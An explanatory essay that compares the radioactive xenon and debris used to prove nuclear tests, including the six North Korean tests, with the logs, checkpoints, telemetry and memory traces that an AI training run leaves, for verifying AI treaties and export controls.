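# What evidence a finished AI training run leaves, compared with the radioactive traces of a nuclear test

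## Nuclear tests and training runs as past events to be proved

A nuclear test is the trial explosion of a nuclear weapon. A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months on many chips, that turns starting values into a working AI model. A government may want to prove afterwards that another country carried out either one. Methods for proving nuclear tests go back to the 1950s, but the problem is new for training runs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers treaties that would forbid training above a set amount of computing, or training without a licence. A state that signed such a treaty would want to know whether the others had kept to it. Export controls raise the same problem without a treaty, because a government that bars the sale of certain chips abroad will want to know which chips were used to train which foreign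 models.

Investigators can prove a nuclear test days or weeks after it happens because the explosion makes radioactive gas and debris, some of which may leave the site and reach a detector. The question is whether a finished training run also leaves a trace that can prove it happened. A trace is any physical, digital or documentary remainder from which someone can infer a past event, such as a gas, a log file, an electricity bill or a pattern in the finished model.

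### What a nuclear explosion leaves

Nuclear weapons draw at least part of their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei such as those of uranium or plutonium. This leaves lighter atoms, most of them unstable, which continue to decay and give off radiation after the blast. This delayed radiation carries about a tenth of the explosion's energy, according to CTBTO's *Radionuclide monitoring*. (The CTBTO, the Vienna-based organisation for the treaty banning all nuclear tests, runs the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of stations for detecting them.) Neutrons from the explosion also make nearby rock, metal and water radioactive. The debris is worth collecting because physicists can calculate in advance which substances a detonation will produce and in what proportions, as the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains.

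The explosion also shakes the ground, and the shaking is usually the first sign of an underground test. Analysts work out where and when the event happened from the arrival times of seismic waves at several stations, and they estimate its size from the strength of the waves. They then have to distinguish it from other sources of shaking, which include more than 600 recorded earthquakes a day and mining blasts that use several million tons of explosives a year. The shape of the signal helps because an explosion pushes rock outward and sends out strong compression waves, whereas in an earthquake rock slides sideways, which produces relatively more shear and surface waves.

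Seismology can establish that there was an explosion but, according to CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis*, not reliably that it was nuclear, since chemical explosives shake the ground too. Only the radioactive products can settle that. In a deep, well-sealed test the solid products stay in the rock, but xenon is a gas that hardly reacts with anything, and some of it can seep out through cracks and travel on the wind. After North Korea's first test, in 2006, a station in Canada detected xenon two weeks later and 7,500 km away, according to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. The CTBTO reports that monitors found none after the second test, in 2009.

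### What happens in a training run

Most developers publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in the United States, is an exception. Its Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the institute released the data, code, training logs and intermediate versions along with the finished models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

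A language model converts text to numbers, then multiplies and adds these with a large set of other numbers, called weights, to produce a score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A good model and a useless one of the same design differ only in the values of their weights. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.

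The weights need starting values before training begins, and these cannot all be the same, or training would adjust large blocks of weights identically. The program therefore takes the values from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure whose output looks random but is determined by a single number, the seed. Anyone who runs the same procedure with the same seed gets the same values. The choice of seed is arbitrary. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, uses 42 throughout.

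Then comes the long part. The program takes a batch of text, lets the model predict each next token, and measures how wrong the predictions were. For every weight it calculates the slope of the error, that is, how much the error would rise if that weight rose a little, and it moves the weight a short way in the opposite direction. In its simplest form the update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g$$

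where $g$ is the slope and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Real runs use a more elaborate rule that also keeps running averages of past slopes, but the idea is the same. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 the learning rate peaked at 0.0006, each batch held about 8 million tokens, and the main stage of training went through 5.5 trillion tokens, which works out at not quite 700,000 updates. A finished weight is thus its starting value plus the sum of several hundred thousand small changes.

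The seed and the data do not fully determine the result of a training run. *Repetition Mismatch* describes a system in which the number of chips running in parallel affects which passages go into the same batch, even when the seed, the data and the batch size are unchanged. Small rounding differences remain even when the batches are the same. Repeating a run, even approximately, requires its training transcript, which is the full record of the data and their order, the settings and the saved copies.

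Those saved copies are checkpoints, and developers make them mainly because hardware breaks. A checkpoint holds the weights from partway through training, often with the running averages and other data needed to resume, so a crash wipes out hours of work rather than weeks. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes a supercomputer run that also saved copies of the weights alone every 1,000 updates. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 523 checkpoint events in 55 days, or about one every two and a half hours, on a commercial cluster that trained a model named Solar Open.

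A cluster is a set of such machines wired together to work on one job. The Solar Open cluster had 63 machines with eight GPUs each (chips that do many calculations at once), plus the network that joined them and storage for the checkpoints. Olmo 3 trained on 512 GPUs for its first nine and a half days and on 1,024 for the next 35. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the run at about 1.05 million GPU-hours and 1,423 megawatt-hours, which implies a power draw of about 1.4 megawatts when 1,024 GPUs were running.

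When a training run ended, and so how big it was, depends partly on which stages are counted. After its main stage, Olmo 3 went through two short stages on selected data and then about nine days of post-training, which teaches a model to reason at length and follow instructions. The whole sequence took about 56 days and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. After the release, the team went back to its best post-training run, continued it for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and published the result as Olmo 3.1.

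The output of a training run is a file. Olmo 3's 32 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up about 64 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Once the run ends, the cluster is free for the next job.

### Four claims about a run that has ended

An inspector and a foreign government investigating at this point would have quite different access to evidence. An inspector whom a treaty admits to the building can ask for its files and interview its staff, whereas a foreign government may have only what it can see or buy from outside. Wasil and colleagues similarly separate methods that need no permission from the suspected state, such as satellite images and customs data, from inspections, which need it.

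The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, recommends monitoring computing hardware, partly because large clusters are hard to hide and easy to measure. This is a sound reason to monitor them, but an inspector trying to prove that a training run took place needs further evidence, because a cluster's existence today shows only that someone could have trained a large model there.

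Nuclear monitoring has a useful habit here, which is to split the problem up. The National Research Council distinguishes detecting an event, locating it, identifying it as an explosion, and finally characterising and attributing it, which covers its size, whether it was nuclear and who was responsible. Different instruments do different parts. For a training run the corresponding list has four claims:

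1. The run took place.
2. It was of a certain size.
3. It used certain chips.
4. A certain party carried it out.

How hard it is to prove that a training run took place depends on what the developer did with the model. If the developer published it, the weights are proof of a run. If the developer kept it private, an inspector has to distinguish training from other uses of large clusters, such as answering users' queries with a finished model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes chips with built-in verification, offers a partial solution. If verifiers can match every public model to a run they have checked, a large unchecked run becomes less likely. They still can't rule one out, because a state that hides a run would presumably hide the model as well.

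The size of a training run means its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in FLOP. Compute is the counterpart of a bomb's explosive yield, but it matters more in deciding whether a treaty was broken. Even a small explosion violates a treaty that bans all nuclear explosions, so yield is secondary. A treaty with a FLOP threshold permits most training, and a run may violate it only because its compute exceeded the threshold.

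The type of chip matters mainly because of export controls, while the identity of whoever carried out the test or training run matters to everyone. The location of an underground nuclear test is strong evidence of who carried it out, because it is hard to dig a test shaft in another state's territory. But an AI developer can rent chips in another jurisdiction, as the UN board points out, so the company, the owner of the machines and the host country can be three separate parties.

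The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how easily these claims can be confused. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a chip that the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and of using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (quoted in Stan 2026, *White House*). Nobody doubted that Moonshot had carried out a training run, because it had just published the model. The charge was about the chips, and Kratsios said "likely", which leaves open whether Moonshot trained this model on the chips it had access to. He also alleged that Moonshot had trained on the outputs of Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Chow notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that such outputs had gone into K3, and AI researchers had to argue from the two models' release dates.

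Technical evidence about the chips came in November, when Will DePue published an analysis of the weights, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. DePue matched K3's starting values to Blackwell, the chip family that includes the GB300. The match is very strong evidence that Blackwell hardware generated those values. As DePue acknowledged, it supports but does not prove the inference that the same kind of hardware did the training, and it does not show where the chips were or how Moonshot got access to them. DePue's estimate that the run used 2,000 to 3,000 GPUs for two to three months assumes that the training was also done on Blackwell.

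### Five properties of a trace

Traces differ in what they can prove, and also in how far anyone can rely on finding them. Five properties matter for this.

- Whether the trace is involuntary, meaning that the event produces it whether or not the actor wants it. A developer can simply decline to write a technical report.
- Whether it leaves the site. If it does, a foreign government can look for it without asking; if it stays inside, someone has to open the door.
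- How long it lasts. The relevant comparison is with the time it takes for somebody to become suspicious and get to the evidence, which for a secret run could be months.
- How specifically it points to the event. Mining blasts resemble small tests on a seismometer, and a cluster that draws 1.4 megawatts may be training a model or doing something else.
- How easily someone can remove or fake it. Wasil and colleagues list doctored logs among the ways to defeat a data-centre inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives a neater example, in which a developer hands over "training" code that only overwrites the weights with values worked out beforehand.

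A fission explosion always produces radioactive xenon, which can escape even from deep underground, cross an ocean, and stay detectable for days to weeks. The proportions of its isotopes usually distinguish a bomb from a reactor, though some civilian sources produce similar proportions. A well-sealed shaft may contain the gas, but the tester cannot recover it once it reaches the atmosphere.

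## Radioactive xenon and debris after a nuclear test

North Korea has announced six nuclear tests, and seismometers detected all of them within minutes. Radioactive xenon has been detected much less reliably. *Review of scientific publications on radioxenon signals at IMS stations*, by Kalinowski, Bourgouin and colleagues, found a clear association with xenon for two of the tests, a possible one for two more and none for the other two. So the gas does not always escape in measurable amounts. When it does, it may emerge weeks after the test. Other products of the explosion stay at the site for decades.

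### How the xenon forms

A uranium or plutonium nucleus can split in many ways, so a bomb produces hundreds of isotopes (varieties of an element that differ in the mass of the nucleus). The fission yield of an isotope is the percentage of fissions that produce it, directly or through later decays. The yield of xenon-133 is roughly 7%. *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test using long-range atmospheric transport* (De Meutter, Camps and colleagues, 2017) uses a yield of 0.06% for xenon-131m, less than a hundredth of that. The "m" means that the nucleus holds extra energy that it later releases as radiation. Monitors look for these two isotopes and for xenon-133m and xenon-135.

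The explosion itself produces very little of this xenon directly. Fragments of mass 133 mostly start as elements such as tin and antimony, which decay to iodine-133 and then to xenon-133. Iodine-133 has a half-life of 20.8 hours, so xenon keeps forming for days. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) runs monitoring stations at Takasaki and on Okinawa. Its 2021 review of its work for the test-ban treaty, *包括的核実験禁止条約(CTBT)に関する原子力機構の役割と最近の活動状況*, reports that a plutonium bomb directly produces 0.035 petabecquerels of xenon-133 per kiloton of explosive yield. (A becquerel is one decay per second, and a petabecquerel is 10^15 becquerels.) The total once the iodine has decayed is about 11.5 petabecquerels per kiloton, calculated from De Meutter and colleagues' numbers.

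The delay matters because iodine and xenon behave differently underground. Liu, Kalinowski and colleagues describe the sequence in *Characterization of CTBT-Relevant Radioxenon Detections at IMS Stations*. The heat of the explosion melts the walls of a growing cavity, and the melt collects in a puddle at the bottom. As the vapour above it cools, iodine condenses and mixes into the melt, which also takes up much of the other debris and later hardens into a kind of glass. The roof then falls in, and the collapse spreads upward, leaving a column of rubble called a chimney. Xenon stays a gas, so any that forms in the cavity can move up through the rubble. Xenon that forms inside the puddle mostly stays there, though a little may escape into the cavity.

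### How it gets out

In December 1970 an American test named Baneberry, a 10-kiloton explosion 270 metres under Nevada, vented to the surface. It released about 6% of the radioactivity it produced, according to a talk on radionuclide monitoring, *核実験監視に係る放射性核種監視の現状* (Oda, 2009). The cloud reportedly rose to about 3,000 metres. Venting usually results from a leak in the stemming, the material that seals the shaft, or from a natural crack that reaches the surface. Large vents carry particles as well as gas, while smaller ones carry mostly noble gases, a barely reactive group that includes xenon.

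If the explosion does not vent, the gas has to travel through cracks in the rock. At first, heat and leftover pressure push it upward. Later, changes in air pressure move it through a process called barometric pumping. When a storm lowers the air pressure, gas flows up the cracks and some of it soaks into the surrounding porous rock. When the pressure rises again, the gas in the cracks goes back down, but the gas in the rock stays and starts from higher up at the next storm. *Predicting multiphase flow and tracer transport for an underground chemical explosive test* (2026) describes barometric pumping as the main control on seepage weeks to months after an explosion.

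Carrigan, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions*, measured how fast gas can rise at a former test site in Nevada. A 1989 explosion 600 metres underground had left a chimney whose top was 200 metres below the surface. For ten days in 2012, the team pumped air and a tracer gas into the chimney. This raised the pressure by about 40 millibars, which they estimated was only 10 to 20% of the increase that heat from a fresh explosion would cause. The tracer still reached the surface directly above in less than two days, whereas their model had predicted that barometric pumping alone would take months.

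It is less clear whether such seepage can be detected from far away. The Congressional Research Service wrote in *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* (2010) that gas seeping out more than a few weeks after a test was unlikely to be detectable hundreds of miles away. But in simulations reported in *Gas transport across the low-permeability containment zone of an underground nuclear explosion*, late seepage from a 5-kiloton test at the Nevada site produced plumes that current methods could detect more than 1,000 km away. That site is one of the leakier ones, however. Jordan, Stauffer and colleagues found in *Radionuclide Gas Transport through Nuclear Explosion-Generated Fracture Networks* (2015) that wider cracks had opposite effects in granite and in tuff, a volcanic rock, because an explosion breaks the two in different patterns.

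Testers have reasons to keep radioactive gas and debris underground. Fallout brings complaints from neighbours, and escaped particles would let foreign laboratories study the weapon. The American record suggests that containment improves greatly with practice. From August 1963, when the United States agreed to stop testing in the air, to the end of 1970, 101 of its 335 tests accidentally released radiation. The government tightened its procedures after the Baneberry test, and from 1971 to the last test in 1992, only 6 of 388 did. Engineers buried the devices deeper than they otherwise needed to and sealed the shafts against gas. The choice of rock also matters, because the heat of the explosion turns water into steam and releases carbon dioxide from carbonates, and both gases raise the pressure in the cavity.

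A larger bomb can be easier to contain than a small one. It pushes the surrounding rock outward, and the rock then springs back and squeezes shut the cracks around the cavity.

Complete containment was rarer than the accident figures suggest, because crews often deliberately released gas when they drilled into the cavity for samples. Oda counts 44.5% of the 723 American tests after the 1963 treaty as fully contained and 39.7% as having these operational releases. The Soviet record was worse. According to Russian papers, there were releases from every underground test at Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, and from about half of those at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

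### From the test site to a detector

Wind greatly dilutes the gas. One sample that the Takasaki station collected in April 2013 contained 3.05 millibecquerels of xenon-133 per cubic metre of air. That is about 2,000 atoms per cubic metre, one of which decays every five and a half minutes. No detector could detect so little xenon in the open air, so a station first has to extract the xenon from a large volume of air.

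At Yellowknife, in northern Canada, a machine called SPALAX draws in air all day and separates the xenon with membranes and ovens of activated charcoal. *North Korean nuclear test of October 9th, 2006* (Stocki, Ungar and colleagues, 2011) explains that this makes the xenon about three million times as concentrated as in the air outside. A germanium detector then measures the energies of the X-rays and gamma rays, which differ from one isotope to another. A different machine at Takasaki, called SAUNA, takes a sample every 12 hours. It removes most of the background by counting only when an electron and a gamma ray of the right energy appear at the same instant, as happens when xenon-133 decays.

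Particles are simpler to measure, because a pump can draw air through a filter and a detector can measure what sticks. The International Monitoring System (IMS) is planned to have 80 particle stations, half of them also equipped for xenon. In July 2021, 72 stations were certified for particles and 25 for xenon. Including seismic and acoustic stations, 306 of the planned 321 were certified by August 2024, according to JAEA (2024).

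To find out where the xenon came from, analysts run a weather model backwards from the station. For each possible place and time of release they calculate a dilution factor $M$, so that

$$C = S \times M$$

where $S$ is the amount released and $C$ the concentration at the station. They do this for every square of a grid, typically about 55 km on a side, and look for squares from which some plausible release would reproduce both the samples that contained xenon and the ones that did not. The result is a region, often a large one. But the seismometers have normally supplied a precise location by then, so it is enough to check whether the region includes it.

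The wind dilutes every xenon isotope equally, so the dilution factor $M$ cancels out when analysts divide the concentration of one isotope by that of another. However far the xenon travels, only radioactive decay changes the ratio on the way.

### Dating an explosion from two isotopes

Radiochemists were already dating nuclear explosions in 1949, when filters on American aircraft over the Pacific collected dust from the first Soviet test. A laboratory separated out isotopes of barium, cerium, molybdenum and other elements, measured how fast each was decaying, and calculated when it had formed. Only a bomb would make all of them at the same moment. Gas from an underground test usually provides only one or two isotopes of xenon, but the calculation is similar.

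If the activity of an isotope is $A_0$ at the start and its half-life is $T$, then after a time $t$ the activity is

$$A(t) = A_0 \times 2^{-t/T}$$

The table applies this to the four isotopes at 12 and 55 days, the delays before IMS stations first detected xenon from the 2006 and 2013 tests.

| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 12 days | Left after 55 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.14 hours | less than a billionth | nothing |
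| Xenon-133m | 2.20 days | 2.3% | 0.000003% |
| Xenon-133 | 5.25 days | 21% | 0.07% |
| Xenon-131m | 11.84 days | 50% | 4% |

By day 55, xenon-133 has gone through about 10.5 half-lives and xenon-131m only 4.6. The ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-131m halves every 9.4 days, so it has dropped to about 1/57 of its starting value. An analyst who knows the starting ratio can count the halvings to get the age of the gas.

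This would be all there was to it if the xenon had been there from the beginning. Most of it forms later, though, and for xenon-131m the delay is long. Its parent, iodine-131, has a half-life of 8.02 days, and about 1% of iodine-131 decays lead to xenon-131m. The amount of xenon-131m therefore rises from almost nothing, peaks after about two weeks and then declines. If $F$ is the number of xenon-131m atoms that the iodine will ever produce, the number present at time $t$ is

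$$N(t) = F\,\frac{\lambda_I}{\lambda_I-\lambda_X}\left(e^{-\lambda_X t}-e^{-\lambda_I t}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is 0.693 divided by the half-life, for iodine-131 ($I$) and xenon-131m ($X$). At day 55 this gives 9.7% of $F$ instead of 4%. The same correction barely changes xenon-133, which goes from 0.07% to 0.08%, because iodine-133 decays so much faster. An analyst who left out the iodine would see more xenon-131m than expected and date the explosion almost ten days too early.

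The formula assumes that the xenon stays mixed with its iodine, but in a real cavity some of it separates. Liu and colleagues applied a model of this kind to the Takasaki sample, which had 5.4 times as much xenon-133 activity as xenon-131m. They got an age of 47.3 days if the bomb used uranium and 45.5 if it used plutonium. They reasonably call this close to the true age of 54.5 days, but their 95% range for uranium, 41.7 to 51.7 days, excludes it. Xenon that separates from its iodine early, for example by drifting into a tunnel, stops gaining xenon-131m and so looks younger than it is, which would produce an error in this direction. JAEA's analysts put the age at about 55 days from the same detection. An estimate that depends this much on assumptions about the rock is much less precise than a seismometer's, which times the explosion to the second, but it is useful because it connects the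 gas to the explosion.

If a station catches all four xenon isotopes early, analysts can plot the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 against that of xenon-133m to xenon-131m. Xenon from bombs falls on one side of a line and xenon from most reactors on the other, whatever the date of the explosion. But xenon-135 disappears within days, so this method works only when the gas escapes quickly.

Identifying the bomb's fuel is harder still. Uranium and plutonium produce quite different amounts of xenon directly, but within two days most of the xenon has come from iodine, which both fuels produce in nearly the same proportions. Don Barr, a retired radiochemist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, calculated that analysts would have an hour or two to tell uranium from plutonium by the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133.

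### The six North Korean tests

The first test, on 9 October 2006, was the smallest, at less than a kiloton, and its trace appeared soonest. American intelligence reported radioactive debris in air samples collected on 11 October, but did not say whether the debris included particles or was only gas. A Swedish team flew equipment to South Korea, began sampling within three days of the test and found radioactive xenon in every sample.

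The IMS then had only ten of its 40 xenon systems, none of them near North Korea. Its models predicted that the gas would reach Yellowknife on 22 October and peak on the 23rd and 27th. CTBTO staff reported that the station detected xenon-133 from 21 October, 12 days after the test, with peaks on the 21st and 25th. Stocki and colleagues checked the most likely alternative source, the Chalk River nuclear laboratories in Ontario. Emissions there had been normal that month, and gas from the laboratories would have arrived in a different pattern. The nearest particle stations, two in Japan and one in Alaska, detected nothing, even when laboratories remeasured the filters.

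The second test, on 25 May 2009, was several times stronger, and at least 61 seismic stations recorded it. The IMS had more xenon stations in the region by then, but they detected nothing attributable to the test. Neither did the South Koreans or a US Air Force plane, according to Physics Today's *The missing radionuclides from North Korea's nuclear test* (2009).

Staff at the treaty organisation's data centre used this to estimate how much gas had escaped. They modelled the plume from a 4-kiloton explosion that vented immediately. Nearby stations should have detected the xenon-133 even if only 0.1% of it had escaped, so the staff concluded that the rock had held in more than 99.9%. The estimate assumes that the explosion was nuclear. It also applies to a prompt release, and does little to rule out a leak weeks later, after most of the gas had decayed.

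Without xenon, nobody outside North Korea could prove that the 2009 explosion was nuclear. US intelligence said it "probably" was. Geoffrey Forden of MIT calculated that North Korea could have produced the seismic signal by trucking 2,500 tons of TNT into a chamber over two months, at four ten-ton loads a day. Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, thought this technically possible but highly implausible, because so much explosive would have had to go off at once and someone would probably have noticed the preparations.

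The third test, on 12 February 2013, also seemed at first to have left no detectable trace. JAEA's analysts watched the stations around North Korea for three weeks and found nothing significant, as they report in *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea*. Then, 55 days after the explosion, Takasaki detected xenon-133 and xenon-131m together, about 1,000 km from the site. A few days later the station at Ussuriysk, in the Russian Far East, detected lower levels. CTBTO (2013) announced that the gas "could be attributed" to the test, while its staff were still checking for other sources.

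Ringbom and colleagues (2014), in *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*, concluded that the xenon had escaped about seven weeks after the explosion, in more than one release. Each release amounted to 1 to 10% of the xenon from a 10-kiloton explosion. They could not tell from the ratios whether the bomb had used uranium or plutonium. Carrigan and colleagues' simulations suggest that the gas at Ussuriysk came straight from the chimney, while the gas at Takasaki had first collected in a tunnel or other space near the surface. *Evaluation of subsurface transport processes of delayed gas signatures applicable to underground nuclear explosions* also mentions that workers may have released the gas by opening tunnels or drilling into the cavity.

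The 2013 case is strong, but it depends on several pieces of evidence taken together. The isotope ratio alone was within Takasaki's normal range, which is explained by emissions from reactors and medical-isotope plants. The unusual finding was a high concentration of both isotopes at once, of about the right age. De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2018), in *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test*, traced the gas back using 51 versions of the weather and found two likely sources, the test site and an area near the border between China and Mongolia.

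North Korea conducted two nuclear tests in 2016, the first on 6 January. Two days later, South Korea's nuclear safety agency reported a minuscule amount of xenon, not significantly above normal (Reuters, *South Korea detects small amount of xenon after N.Korea nuclear test*, 2016). In mid-February, the Takasaki monitoring station recorded raised xenon-133 in five consecutive samples. De Meutter and colleagues (2017) showed that a late leak from the test site would explain these readings, and that air pressure at the site was low at about the right time. Such a leak would have released at least 1.3% of the xenon-133 from a 10-kiloton explosion.

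Takasaki found no xenon-131m, which weakens the case because there was no ratio from which to date the gas. De Meutter and colleagues calculated that the xenon-131m would have been slightly too faint to detect, so its absence does not count against a nuclear test. But xenon-133 at Takasaki had also risen above 1 millibecquerel per cubic metre six times in 2015, a year without a test. The researchers rule out a single distant civil source of normal size but not a local one. JAEA uses the word "possible", which seems right.

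After North Korea's nuclear test of 9 September 2016, South Korea's regulator took samples twice a day from 12 September and found no xenon. The regulator suggested that too little had escaped or that the wind had carried the gas elsewhere, according to TASS's *Seoul says radiation levels under control amid North Korea's nuclear test*.

North Korea's sixth test, on 3 September 2017, was by far its largest. *A Multi-Technology Analysis of the 2017 North Korean Nuclear Test* (Gaebler and Ceranna, 2018) estimates the yield at several hundred kilotons. South Korea's Nuclear Safety and Security Commission soon reported detecting xenon-133 nine times on land, at a single detector, and four times at sea. One of its commissioners said the gas came from North Korea. The commission found no other telltale isotopes and none of the tritium that accompanies a hydrogen bomb, so it could not determine what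 kind of bomb had been tested, according to Daily Sabah's *South Korea confirms radioactive gas found after N Korea's nuclear test* (2017).

Gaebler and Ceranna's modelling rules out the test site as the source of the xenon that stations in the region measured that September, which casts doubt on the South Korean attribution. They think detections at Ussuriysk in October fit a delayed leak better. Kalinowski and colleagues list those detections as a possible association, with medium confidence.

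The largest explosion thus left weaker xenon evidence than the smallest. North Korea also announced all six tests, so analysts knew the place and time and could search months of data for a match. Of the 132 samples behind the later and less certain associations, only 11 had unusually high xenon-133, so a routine screen would have missed most of them. *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (De Geer, 2012) makes the one claim of an unannounced test, based on radioactive xenon and its decay products, and that claim remains in dispute.

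### What stays at the site

Someone who can get to the test site has much longer to find evidence, such as argon-37, a gas that forms when neutrons from the explosion hit calcium in the rock. Calcium is almost everywhere, making up about 4% of the Earth's crust. Argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days, so about 0.07% of it remains after a year, whereas xenon-133 falls to that fraction in 55 days. Civil industry produces virtually no argon-37, so a local concentration of it in the soil would be very hard to explain without a nuclear explosion.

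Roland Purtschert, a specialist at the University of Bern, believes that automatic stations could also detect argon-37 from a distance. In an early trial from January 2016 to March 2019, JAEA helped collect air samples near Takasaki for measurement in Bern. The results showed no link to any of the three tests in those years, but they did establish normal levels. Krypton-85 lasts far longer, with a half-life of nearly 11 years, but it is of little use for long-range detection because plants that reprocess nuclear fuel have released so much of it into the air.

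The test-ban treaty provides for on-site inspections, in which a team would search the suspected area for these gases and for visible signs such as melted snow, damaged plants or pebbles that the shock had thrown into bushes. Carrigan and colleagues' experiment suggests that the team should start as soon as possible and take gas samples when the air pressure is falling. The team should also measure radon, a gas that occurs naturally in soil, which rose to 10 to 15 times its later level while they were pumping air into the old chimney. Because a single xenon measurement can require 2,000 litres of gas from the ground, the radon readings would help inspectors decide when to sample.

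Failing that, the team can drill into the cavity, which holds the solid products that did not escape. These include caesium-137 (half-life about 30 years) and any leftover plutonium-239 (about 24,000 years). Such debris stays informative for a very long time. In 2010, researchers analysed 7.5 grams of material from the first American test, in 1945, and could still work out several characteristics of the bomb.

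Drilling could therefore still show whether the 2009 explosion was nuclear, but until the treaty takes effect, inspectors can visit the North Korean site only if North Korea lets them in. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and in August 2024 nine had not, including the United States, China, Russia and North Korea. Even with the treaty in force, an inspection would need 30 votes in a 51-member council.

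## Logs, saved copies and wear in the computers

Most of the evidence of a training run stays at the site, like the debris of a well-sealed nuclear test. Inspectors who get inside the data centre should find plenty of it, because large runs break down often and operators record a lot about their machines to find out why. Operators choose to keep most of these records and can delete them. A few traces build up on the chips regardless of what operators choose, but inspectors can learn little from them about what the chips were doing.

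### What each layer records

A run begins as a request to a scheduler, the program that divides a cluster's machines among jobs. Slurm, made by SchedMD, is one of the most widely used schedulers. SchedMD says Slurm can list each job's user, machines, start and end times, full launch command and number of restarts, along with any machine whose failure ended the job.

An inspector can calculate a ceiling on training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the hours they ran and their maximum speed. Olmo 3 used 1.05 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100, which can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual for training, so the run can't have used more than about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure is lower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. It is harder to establish what the job did, because users can give it any name.

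While the job runs, monitoring software reads the sensors in each machine. The Solar Open cluster had four collecting programs per machine, which took readings every 30 seconds and covered about 751 measures, according to *From Detection to Recovery*. Over 55 days, that is about 158,000 readings of each measure. Perlmutter, an American supercomputer, samples its GPUs every 10 seconds, and users cannot change this rate, according to *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025). In a secret government run, however, the operator would be on the same side as the user and could change it for them.

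GPU utilisation is less informative than it sounds, because NVIDIA defines it as the percentage of time during which at least one program was running on the GPU. A trivial program that never stops would score 100%. Power draw is more useful. Training typically holds hundreds of chips near full power for weeks, while the power used to serve a finished model rises and falls with demand over the day. But other heavy work can also run around the clock. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that inspectors would struggle to classify work from power readings if a state were trying to disguise it. They think classification may be feasible if inspectors can see the code for a while, because they could then compare other readings with those from work they had correctly identified.

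Training also produces heavy traffic between machines, because each chip calculates slopes for its share of the batch and the chips have to combine their results before the next update. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes software that handles this exchange and checks the network cards at intervals of microseconds, which catches brief stutters that ordinary monitoring misses. The measurements feed a platform that raises alerts, isolates faulty parts and opens repair tickets. These tickets could be useful to an inspector. A technician has to fetch and fit each replacement part, so a burst of replacements may still appear in the stock lists after the measurements are gone.

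The most specific records come from the developers. They normally log the model's error and the learning rate in an experiment tracker, a program that plots these values so that the team can see whether training is going well. Code repositories hold the training program, with a name and date for each change. An inspector who found an error curve falling over 700,000 updates, along with the settings and the code, would have little doubt that a run took place and would know roughly how large it was. But a developer who wanted to hide the run could keep these records on a server in another building.

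### Lifetimes

The table puts the traces in order of how long they usually last, as one might do with isotopes.

| Trace | Usual lifetime | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip memory | Seconds to minutes after power-off, or until the next job | The model itself |
| Monitoring data | 15 days on a common default setting | Load, power, temperature |
| Temporary storage | Weeks | Recent checkpoints and data |
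| Archived checkpoints | Until the developer deletes them | The model at several stages |
| Scheduler records | No limit on Slurm's default setting | Who used which machines, and when |
| Permanent error counts | The life of the board | Memory faults since manufacture |
| Ageing of the silicon | The life of the chip | Heavy use, roughly |

Most of the lifetimes in the table depend on settings or habits, unlike half-lives, so an inspector can't work out the age of a run from what is missing. Digital records also tend to disappear all at once instead of fading. For example, once monitoring data passes its age limit, the database deletes all of it.

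### Recovering a model from memory

During a run, the model's weights are in the chips' memory, which stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and the contents fade soon after the power goes off. Even if the power stayed on, the next job would overwrite them. To get the model from memory, an inspector would have to arrive before either happened.

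*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) showed that small models can be recovered from images of a computer's memory. Its example is a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes. The car's model may have kept learning after it left the factory, in which case nobody else has a copy. The recovery program uses an image of the main memory and one of the GPU memory. The GPU holds the weights as long stretches of numbers with no markers between layers, so the program first finds the model's description in main memory and uses it to divide up the numbers. It then loads the model on another machine for testing. The team recovered all 30 models it tried without an error, and some of the memory images came from machines that were still training.

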